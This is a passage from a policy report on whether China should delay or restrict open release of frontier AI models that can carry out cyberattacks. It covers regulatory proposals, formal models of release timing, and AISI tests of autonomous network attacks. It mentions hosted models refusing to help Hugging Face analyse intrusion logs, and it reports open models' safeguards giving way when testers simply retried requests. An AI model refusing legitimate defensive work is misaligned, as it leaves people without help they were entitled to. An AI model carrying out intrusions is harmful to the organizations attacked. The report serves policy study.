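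Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects a delayed release but doubts it would look much like Glasswing. Anthropic chose its own partners, whereas in China a government agency would start the process and approve the list. He would put state electricity and petroleum companies near the top, because their systems are probably full of flaws. Choosing private companies would be more delicate. If Zhipu built the model, its competitor Alibaba would need early access, since much government infrastructure runs on Alibaba's cloud.

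### Chinese proposals for tiers

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would separate ordinary models from dangerous ones. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May 2026 at the Supreme People's Court roundtable.

| Technology | Treatment under Chen's proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file with the regulator and may release openly |
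| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology affecting national security | No open release in principle, or only within a strictly controlled scope |

This plan would leave basic general models open but treat any model near the frontier as strategic, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it could delay a model that is excellent at office work but poor at hacking, as K3 appears to be.

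Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state social science fund, proposes a list of models that developers would be barred from publishing. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or could help find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's criterion is closer to the actual danger than Chen's, but its vulnerability clause is too broad. Anthropic says that many generally available models can already find large numbers of software flaws, and it attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Read literally, the rule would bar the publication of almost every good programming model. A workable version would need a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a whole attack without human help, and a test that regulators trust.

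Neither proposal is law, but by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to a national audience.

### The Chinese case against control

The Zhipu engineer who told Cheung and Wang that open release changes little for China's security was speaking about the most advanced Chinese models of July 2026. He said few people have enough compute to run them at a threatening scale. Kevin Xu similarly thinks a malicious group would need its own cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Xu wants governments to work with the limited number of companies that own that much compute, and he sees little difference between open and hosted models once defenders have had early access.

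Zakaria's estimate is far lower. He thinks a group could run K3 on about a dozen chips for a couple of million dollars, which is expensive but possible for many organizations. The two men seem to have different threats in mind, since a campaign against thousands of targets at once might need a cluster like the one Xu describes, but a single break-in would not. Schneider doubts that cloud companies would catch every criminal who rented their chips, given how long a major bank helped Iran evade sanctions. Sheehan adds that North Korea and well-funded criminal organizations have the skill and money to run open models themselves.

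The engineer's other claim, that the United States already has stronger models, is more convincing, because an American intelligence agency gains little from a Chinese model that is worse than its own. But the claim doesn't address what anyone else could gain from the model, and it weakens as Chinese models improve.

Critics also say restriction only delays access. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that open models will soon match Mythos, and that governments should spend money on faster repairs and stronger networks rather than on restricting access to models. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. This objection is weaker for China than for most countries. If Chinese companies are likely to release the first open model that strong, Beijing's decision would affect when everyone else gets one.

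Another Chinese argument is that possessing weights is itself a form of security. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang cite, list three dangers of relying on a foreign hosted model: data leaves the country, nobody can inspect the system, and the provider can end the service. The last of these happened in June 2026. According to the Stimson Center, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both products entirely because the order was too complicated to follow. A hosted Chinese model would keep data at home and allow oversight, but Zhang and Xu think the provider could still cut off its users. An army or a bank that has the weights on its own machines can run the model offline and adapt it to classified data.

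That is a good reason for Chinese institutions to hold the weights, but a much weaker one for publishing them. The government can require Zhipu to deliver a model to the army without putting it on Hugging Face, as happens in ChinaTalk's "black box" scenario. Kevin Xu argues that publication itself improves security, comparing open models to a park that becomes safer once it has lights. Outside researchers may well find defects that the developer missed, but releasing a corrected version doesn't fix the copies already in circulation.

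A model shared only within China is also hard to keep there. A few ministries can guard a set of files, but if every provincial bank and hospital has a copy, one careless administrator or dishonest employee can leak it. The more widely Beijing shares a dangerous model inside China to improve security, the closer it comes to releasing it openly.

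## Whether open release helps attackers or defenders more

Restricting an AI model delays only the people who can't get something as good elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights, distill a hosted version or buy access through an intermediary, while a hospital with two security staff has none of these options. Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Several of the most important inputs are guesses, but the mathematical model makes the argument about delay precise enough to check.

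### How long restriction delays each group

Commey divides the potential users of a dual-use model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the resources to look for a substitute when a developer restricts its model. Opportunistic adversaries attack only when a capable model is cheap and easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software and networks.

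Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that a group still searching has the same chance of success every month, however long it has searched. Each group therefore has a constant acquisition rate, *s* per year for sophisticated adversaries and *d* per year for defenders, and its average wait is one divided by that rate. Commey's baseline sets *s* at 0.95 and *d* at 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. If a group has several routes to a substitute, such as theft and foreign releases, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

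To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each one has the capability and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate *ρ*. A group that finds a substitute at time *T* has discounted access of exp(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. For a group with rate *r*, the average of exp(−*ρT*) over all possible waiting times is *r*/(*r* + *ρ*), so its expected access is

*A* = *r* / [*ρ*(*r* + *ρ*)].

This value rises with *r*, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries longer access than defenders exactly when *s* is greater than *d*. With *ρ* = 0.35, adversaries get 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), about 2.09, and defenders get 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), about 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 1/0.35, about 2.86, which would add 0.95 to the defenders' access and 0.77 to the adversaries'.

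A government may care more about a particular date than about total access. The gain from release at a given date depends on how likely a group is to still lack a substitute. After one year, that chance is 39% for the baseline adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Commey also assumes that adversaries get somewhat more out of the model (1.10 against 0.95), and multiplying by these values gives a gain of 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Before about seven months, adversaries gain more, because most of both groups would still be searching for a substitute and adversaries get more out of the model. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full capability at any date, since few of them would have found a substitute.

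China's strongest adversary is a special case. If a rival state already has an adequate substitute for a model, restricting the model does not limit that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey shows that release is then better if the yearly gain in defense and other benefits, minus the yearly cost of new misuse, exceeds *ρ* times the one-time cost of losing control of the weights. This condition states more exactly the Zhipu engineer's argument that the United States already has stronger models, and it also counts misuse by everyone else.

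### When release does more good than control

Longer access for adversaries is only one part of Commey's calculation. Each policy brings a flow of benefits *b*, such as privacy, competition and local control, and a flow of harm *H*. Open release also carries a one-time loss *I*, because the developer cannot recall the weights. The total is

*W* = ∫ exp(−*ρt*)[*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*.

In a simplified version, harm rises in proportion to what adversaries can do and falls in proportion to what defenders can do. The faster adversaries can find a substitute, the less control achieves, while the results of open release stay the same. If the two policies ever change places, they do so at a single rate,

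*s*₀ = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*).

Here *θ* is the net loss from release if adversaries could never have found a substitute, as a share of the total harm they would do with immediate access. If *θ* were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.525 a year, and release would be better whenever adversaries needed less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If *θ* were 0.8, they would have to find one in less than about nine months on average. If *θ* is 1 or more, control is better however quickly they find one, because misuse by opportunists and the permanent loss of control outweigh everything else. If *θ* is zero or less, release is always better.

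The full version allows for large capability gaps to cause disproportionate harm, and it compares four policies. A developer can keep control of the model, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it immediately with safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions. Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then repeated the calculation with narrower and wider ranges for those inputs.

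| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best policy in the main test | Best policy with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey warns that these percentages are not probabilities. They depend heavily on which values the author chose to include. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the combinations in the narrow ranges and 32.3% in the wide ones. The patterns within the main test are more informative. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for adversaries' acquisition rates. So the number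 of casual attackers a release would create matters more here than professionals' acquisition rates, although most arguments about delay concern professionals. The assumed size of the benefits from openness matters about as much as misuse does.

Safeguards make a large difference even though anyone with the weights can remove them. In Commey's baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Without them, open release goes from being close to the best policy to being the worst.

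### Harm that falls abroad

Commey ranks the policies for a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses equally. A private laboratory would instead maximize its profit minus some share *χ* of the harm its release causes. The same weighting can describe a state that gives foreign gains and losses only a fraction *χ* of the weight it gives its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model causes 100 units of harm, 15 of them at home. Publication also prevents 80 units of harm by improving defense, 10 of them at home, and brings the state 12 units in sales and prestige. A planner who weighs all countries equally gets 80 + 12 − 100 = −8 and withholds the model. A state that ignores foreigners gets 10 + 12 − 15 = 7 and publishes it. A state that gives foreign interests a fraction *χ* of the weight it gives its own gets 7 − 15*χ*, so it publishes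 if *χ* is below about 47%.

A state with weak networks at home would decide differently. If 30 of the 100 units of harm fell at home, even the most selfish state would get 10 + 12 − 30 = −8 and withhold the model. A state that ignores harm to foreigners therefore publishes too much only when most of the victims live elsewhere. ChinaTalk's writers expect poorly defended Chinese state companies to be among the first victims of a strong open model, which would give Beijing a selfish reason for caution.

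A state may also disagree with the planner about which attacks are harmful. The planner counts an intrusion by Chinese government hackers into a foreign ministry as a loss, but Beijing may count it as a gain. That gain is a poor reason for open release, because Beijing can give the model to its own hackers without publishing it. Beijing has more reason to count the benefits to defenders abroad, since Chinese users also get the fixes that foreign maintainers make to shared programs.

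### What a head start must achieve

Giving defenders the model first helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If selected defenders finish at a rate *μ* per year and the head start lasts *τ* years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

*P* = [*μ*/(*μ* + *s*)] × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *s*)*τ*)].

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no deadline, and the second accounts for the deadline. Commey's baseline sets *μ* at 2.5, which means defenders take 4.8 months on average. At that rate, they would win about 72% of the time even if the model never became public. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*s* = 4), defenders who get a full year's head start succeed only 11% of the time.

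For China, *s* depends on who withholds the model. If Zhipu alone delays a model, attackers may soon be able to download something similar from Moonshot or DeepSeek. A government order that delayed all three companies' models would prevent this, although attackers could still steal the models or use foreign releases. The same delay should therefore protect Chinese networks better as a national rule than as one company's policy.

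*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race in more detail. In its game, a laboratory first commits to a release date, then a defender and an attacker compete over up to three software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and develop a way to exploit it, or work backward from a patch the defender has shipped. Each player attempts one step a week, and a better model makes every step more likely to succeed.

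Their main result is that defenders gain very little when both sides get the same better model. As both move from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the defender's score rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. A simple calculation from their average success rates helps explain why. The table shows how long each side would need on average to finish its steps for a single flaw, ignoring the attacker's option of studying a released patch.

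| Models available | Attacker ready to exploit the flaw | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

With GPT-4o, the defender releases a patch before the attacker is ready. With the newer models, the attacker is ready first, partly because Mythos's estimated gains are greatest for developing attacks. A defender whose model is one generation ahead of the attacker's finishes first again, but only by about a week and a half. Users then take another nine weeks to install the patch, and no model in the game can shorten that time.

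The best head start in the authors' main case is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When they varied the estimated success rates, some head start was better than none in 80 to 95% of trials. There is little reason to trust the exact length. The success rates came from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. The authors also set the penalty for delay without data, choosing a value at which the best head start would be neither zero nor the maximum.

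In the game, the attacker also has only the older model until the public release. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. Landolt and colleagues therefore probably overstate the protection against foreign intelligence services, and overstate it less against criminals who would have to wait for the release.

### When both sides keep improving

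According to Commey, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the offense-defense balance changes as both sides invest more. The side that benefits can change as investment grows. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one. Attackers can exploit any flaw they find that defenders have not repaired.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Exploitable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Exploitable flaws if defenders repair half |
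|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders repair everything they find, better models help attackers at first and defenders later, because once both sides can find nearly every flaw, few remain that only the attacker knows about. This could produce what Matt Sheehan's contacts expect, a period of chaos followed by more secure software. If defenders repair only half of what they find, better models keep helping attackers, however good the models get. By late May, maintainers had fixed 14% of the open-source flaws reported to them under Project Glasswing, though many were still within the usual repair period.

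The illustration leaves out new flaws, which programmers add constantly, and treats every flaw as equally useful. Still, it shows why Landolt and colleagues' result may not hold over a longer period. They follow at most three flaws for 48 weeks, starting before anyone has found or repaired them, so the damage done before users install patches strongly affects the result. Over a longer period, a state whose organizations install patches promptly could gain from a capability that harms it at first.

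### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

Most of the models' inputs have not been measured directly, but testers have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese models with earlier closed American ones and finds a lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months.

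One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suited people with technical training but little security experience, and eight usually required more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

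AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network without human help. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for it. Across ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when Anthropic released it seven months earlier. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks. A model can also fail in these simulations because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step.

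The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives a similar estimate for general ability, putting GLM-5.2 at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and that developers could not have trained on. The four-month figure may therefore make open models look somewhat better than they are.

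A model a few months behind can be much less capable. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about one-third to just over half as long as the best models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. AISI says its July result cannot show whether open models will repeat that jump on the same schedule.

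Kimi K3, an early test, did not repeat the jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code, while the best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

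K3 came closer on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The assessment is preliminary, and the overall score depends on the single set of browser flaws. But one success in ten still matters because an attacker can run the model again. The simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, and many small companies' networks are no better defended.

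The closed models have since moved further ahead. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, though its designers had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no staff responding to alarms, and an error in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open models reach this level after a similar lag, those of 2027 may get past protection that would stop K3.

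### Safeguards on the Chinese models

These tests also give some evidence of which of Commey's policies Chinese companies are following. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the US-UK assessment. AISI met little resistance from the open models it tested in July. V4-Pro occasionally refused but usually complied when AISI tried again.

That makes the Chinese releases look more like Commey's release with minimal restrictions than release with safeguards. The difference matters because keeping control (−1.459) ranks above release with minimal restrictions (−1.955) but below release with safeguards (−1.112) in the baseline. On these numbers, better refusals would strengthen the case for openness more than a longer head start would. But safeguards are meant to discourage opportunists, and the institutes used professional testers. A casual user may give up after a refusal where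 a determined tester would repeat the request several times, and neither institute measured how often users give up.

### Recorded use by attackers and defenders

CrowdStrike, an American security company, gives the clearest account of a large hacking campaign. Starting on October 17, 2026, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists foreign ministries on several continents and 19 organizations in the United States among the targets. The group used ARTEX, a Chinese program that lets AI models operate hacking tools, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek.

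The number of successful attacks depends on the standard of proof. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 organizations had been compromised, but that count includes likely but unconfirmed intrusions. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine organizations. The gain in speed is better documented. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

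The campaign is weaker evidence about open weights. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a human operator directed the attacks in Mandarin and that the group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX can also work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The published accounts don't establish whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for hosted access. If it used DeepSeek's servers, keeping the weights secret would not have prevented the attacks, though DeepSeek could have closed the account.

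A tool is hard to withdraw after release. ARTEX's developer took the code down in October because of misuse, but copies and a commercial edition remained in circulation. Google's security researchers had already seen several groups using it, including extortion gangs. A tool that spreads among Chinese government hackers can soon reach people who attack Chinese companies.

Hackers seem to care about safeguards and cost. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told Bloomberg that Chinese groups prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable, has weak barriers to misuse and costs little to run. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that, by TeamT5's count, state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The increase may have other causes. American models are also in demand, but TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles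 Li, says their safeguards take much more effort to get around. His remark supports Commey's assumption that safeguards discourage some misuse, though hosted models have monitoring that downloaded models lack.

Open models have also helped defenders. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence from leaving its network. Commey points out that nobody compared GLM-5.2 with an alternative under the same conditions, so how much it contributed to the investigation is unknown. Still, hosted models can refuse requests during an emergency, and in this case an open model let the company continue its analysis.

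The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards. Keeping its weights secret did not prevent the intrusion.

### The cost of running a very large model

The price of a long automated attack attempt varies widely between models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI did not use the Chinese developers' own servers, so it may have paid different prices.

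CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens during a single real intrusion, 14 times the size of AISI's runs. Scaling AISI's costs up to that size gives about $17 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $640 for GLM-5.2 and $1,200 for Opus. At K3's listed price of $3 per million input tokens, reading that many tokens would cost $4,200. Discounts for text a model has already read could reduce that considerably, but K3 would probably still cost far more than V4-Pro.

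Attackers who want to avoid monitoring have to run the model themselves. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips. With H100s, that would be more than three times the number needed to hold the weights. The remaining memory lets the model work on long texts and serve many users at once. A patient attacker with one target could manage with fewer chips, which may explain why Aqib Zakaria's estimate is lower, at about a dozen. Each of those dozen chips would need about 130 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, which is more than an H100 has but within the range of some newer chips.

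TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving K3 by August and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. That seems right for small criminal groups that can use DeepSeek for a few dollars. But $4,200 will not deter a foreign intelligence service that wants a defense company's designs, and neither will the couple of million dollars that Zakaria estimates for the hardware.

High running costs also keep out defenders. A hospital that cannot afford 64 chips has to rent K3 from a cloud provider, which may be enough for checking software but not for handling records that must stay in its own building. Large companies and governments are overrepresented among both the attackers and the defenders who can run K3 privately. Cost therefore limits opportunistic misuse for a time, but it does little to help the smaller organizations that Commey's argument for openness depends on. Smaller or compressed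 versions would make K3 easier to run for both opportunistic attackers and these organizations.

### How quickly defenders can patch

The evidence is good enough to estimate some of the quantities in the argument but not others.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI's tests of two Chinese models |
| Cost of a 100-million-token attempt with an open model | $1.19 to $46 | AISI, from advertised prices |
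| Time for sophisticated adversaries to find a substitute | 1.05 years on average | Commey's assumption |
| Opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter | 62% | Commey's assumption |
| Chance that an attacker or defender completes a step in a week | 4 to 37%, by model and step | Landolt and colleagues' simulated experts |
| Time to repair a flaw in the software industry | 63 days on average | Industry report that Landolt and colleagues use |
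| Time for selected defenders to protect their systems | 4.8 months on average | Commey's assumption |

Commey's comparison depends on the difference between attackers' and defenders' rates, so the measured lag cannot simply replace the assumed time to find a substitute. A lag of four to seven months would mean an acquisition rate of about 1.7 to 3 a year, well above Commey's 0.95, but an open model is available to defenders on the same day, so it raises both rates. The difference between them depends on theft and bought access, which AISI's tests cannot detect. The lag also covers only the time until one particular model matches another on a test, not the time an attacker needs to put the model to use.

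Repair speed matters most for a government considering a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organizations to deal with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but the industry average is 63 days. Neither figure is about Chinese networks, and an average for software companies is probably a poor guide to how quickly a provincial power company with old equipment fixes flaws.

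Commey's formula shows how much the missing figure matters. The table keeps the adversaries' rate at 0.95 and varies only how long defenders take.

| Average time for defenders to put protection in place | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 12-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, close to the industry average for repairs | 71% | 84% | 86% |
| 4.8 months, Commey's baseline | 42% | 60% | 70% |
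| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% |

If Chinese organizations need two months to make repairs, a three-month delay in release gives them a 71% chance of being ready, and extending the delay to a year adds only 15 percentage points. If they need a year, even a 12-month delay fails more often than it succeeds. In that case, Beijing could gain more by paying for faster repairs than by holding the model back longer. Cutting repair time from 12 months to two would raise the chance that a three-month delay succeeds from 20% to 71%, without delaying release further.

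These percentages describe one typical organization, but a country has thousands, and an attacker needs only one that is late to install an update. A regulator could get a better estimate by timing how long ministries, banks and power companies take to install an urgent update they already have. This requires neither a new model nor access to a foreign one.

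## What China did as its models grew stronger, 2025 to 2026

A government can give defenders a head start only if it is willing to hold a model back. Chinese regulators had the power to do so throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026, but apparently let every open release go ahead. In October 2026 they proposed licenses for exporting the strongest models and a ban on exporting some offensive tools, but promised that companies could keep publishing weights. These decisions help test the views described so far, because a government that wanted to spread AI would write different rules from one that feared misuse or wanted to protect its companies' secrets.

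### From encouragement to export controls

Chinese officials first responded to DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025, with enthusiasm. Singer and Sheehan write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that China's leaders seemed surprised by Chinese developers' success. The leaders invited prominent AI figures to high-level Communist Party meetings and urged local governments to use AI sooner in critical infrastructure. They also promised new AI laws but set no limit on open weights that year.

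Beijing first acted against companies that were leaving China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore and builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase. Authorities also investigated whether other AI startups that had expanded abroad had broken export control law. In May the government tightened its scrutiny of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*.

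That spring Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model for the first time. Graham Webster writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that he and some other observers wondered whether other companies would follow. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu then published their new models, so he concluded that Alibaba had made a business decision.

In June and early July, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The Standard's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account, which relies on three unnamed people. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offense under the national security law and restricting who may fund Chinese AI startups. Those two measures would help keep technology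 out of foreign hands, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading weights that a company has published. Two of Reuters' three sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month, praising openness and warning of AI's risks. Ten days after the speech, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the strongest open model. The ministry's discussions with the companies had not yet led to a rule that prevented its release.

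In August, Zhipu carried out security reviews and alerted organizations to weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, according to Ding and Anderson in Bloomberg. They do not report that the government ordered these steps. This is the closest a Chinese company is known to have come to giving defenders a head start.

Announcement 48 followed on October 16. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a Taiwanese report, relays a statement by Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, that officials had begun preparing the revision in the first half of 2026 and had consulted leading companies. Two Beijing lawyers quoted there compared the published text with a draft from a few months earlier and found that officials had adjusted several AI entries and adopted some of the companies' suggestions. The revision was therefore not a hurried reaction to K3. The Manus dispute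 and the announcement of Mythos both fell in the first half of 2026, so the dates alone don't show which mattered more.

### What Announcement 48 would control

Since 2001 the Commerce Ministry has regularly revised a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, industries that China dominates. The October draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

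The table groups the main AI entries as Akin, another law firm, describes them in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| AI technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Tools that generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems | Ban |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services | Ban |
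| High-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems | Ban |
| Certain systems for checking whether media are authentic | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | License |
| Core technology of the strongest large models | License |
| Models trained on "important data" and offered as services | License |
| Agents' planning, tool use and cooperation, above set thresholds | License |
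| Design of certain AI and memory chips, and software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | License |
| Voiceprint recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set thresholds | License |

Only the first of the four bans clearly aims to limit what a foreign user might do with the technology. The bans on agents and on models trained on core data would mainly protect China's own secrets, since such an agent or model could reveal something about the systems or records behind it. The ban on authenticity checks probably serves both purposes, because a forger with the detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

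For the strongest models, "core technology" includes the weights, intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training or inference. An exporter would need a license if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The entries on training data set a separate test, which is whether the developer used important data. China's internet regulator defines this broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model would be exempt from this test if the important data were lawfully public, or if they made up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used and the model met further conditions, such as not reproducing them in its answers. If the share is counted in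 tokens, the limit for a training run of 40 trillion tokens would be 40 billion. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, combines the two tests, so that a large model would need a license only if its developer had also used important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the tests as independent, so that a very large model would need a license whatever data its developer had used.

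### Which models would need a license

The compute threshold would not yet cover any Chinese training run, since even the largest fall well short of it. By the rule of thumb introduced at the start, K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach it only if trained on about 160 trillion tokens. Alibaba announced in September that it plans models with five to ten trillion parameters. If a ten-trillion-parameter model used the same fraction of its parameters for each token as K3 does, training it on 40 trillion tokens would take about 9×10²⁵ FLOP, just short of the threshold.

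The parameter threshold suits China's situation better because a mixture-of-experts model can be very large while using little compute per token. Epoch AI data cited by ChinaTalk show four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the threshold by building a model just below it, and might lose little quality by doing so, since the number of parameters is a design choice.

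The top-ten condition would be the hardest to predict or avoid. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organizations and large industrial platforms, without naming a particular ranking. Possible measures include overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. A cheap model could therefore qualify because many people use it or because its training was efficient, even if it could do nothing dangerous.

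| Model | Two trillion parameters | Top ten on some measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Likely, on general benchmarks |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | Yes | Makes no difference |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Yes | Makes no difference |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | No | Likely in July, when some measures ranked it first among open models |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | No | Possible, through heavy use or efficient training |

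The last column is an informed guess, because rankings disagree and change every few weeks. A company's own test results, such as those behind Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, might not count.

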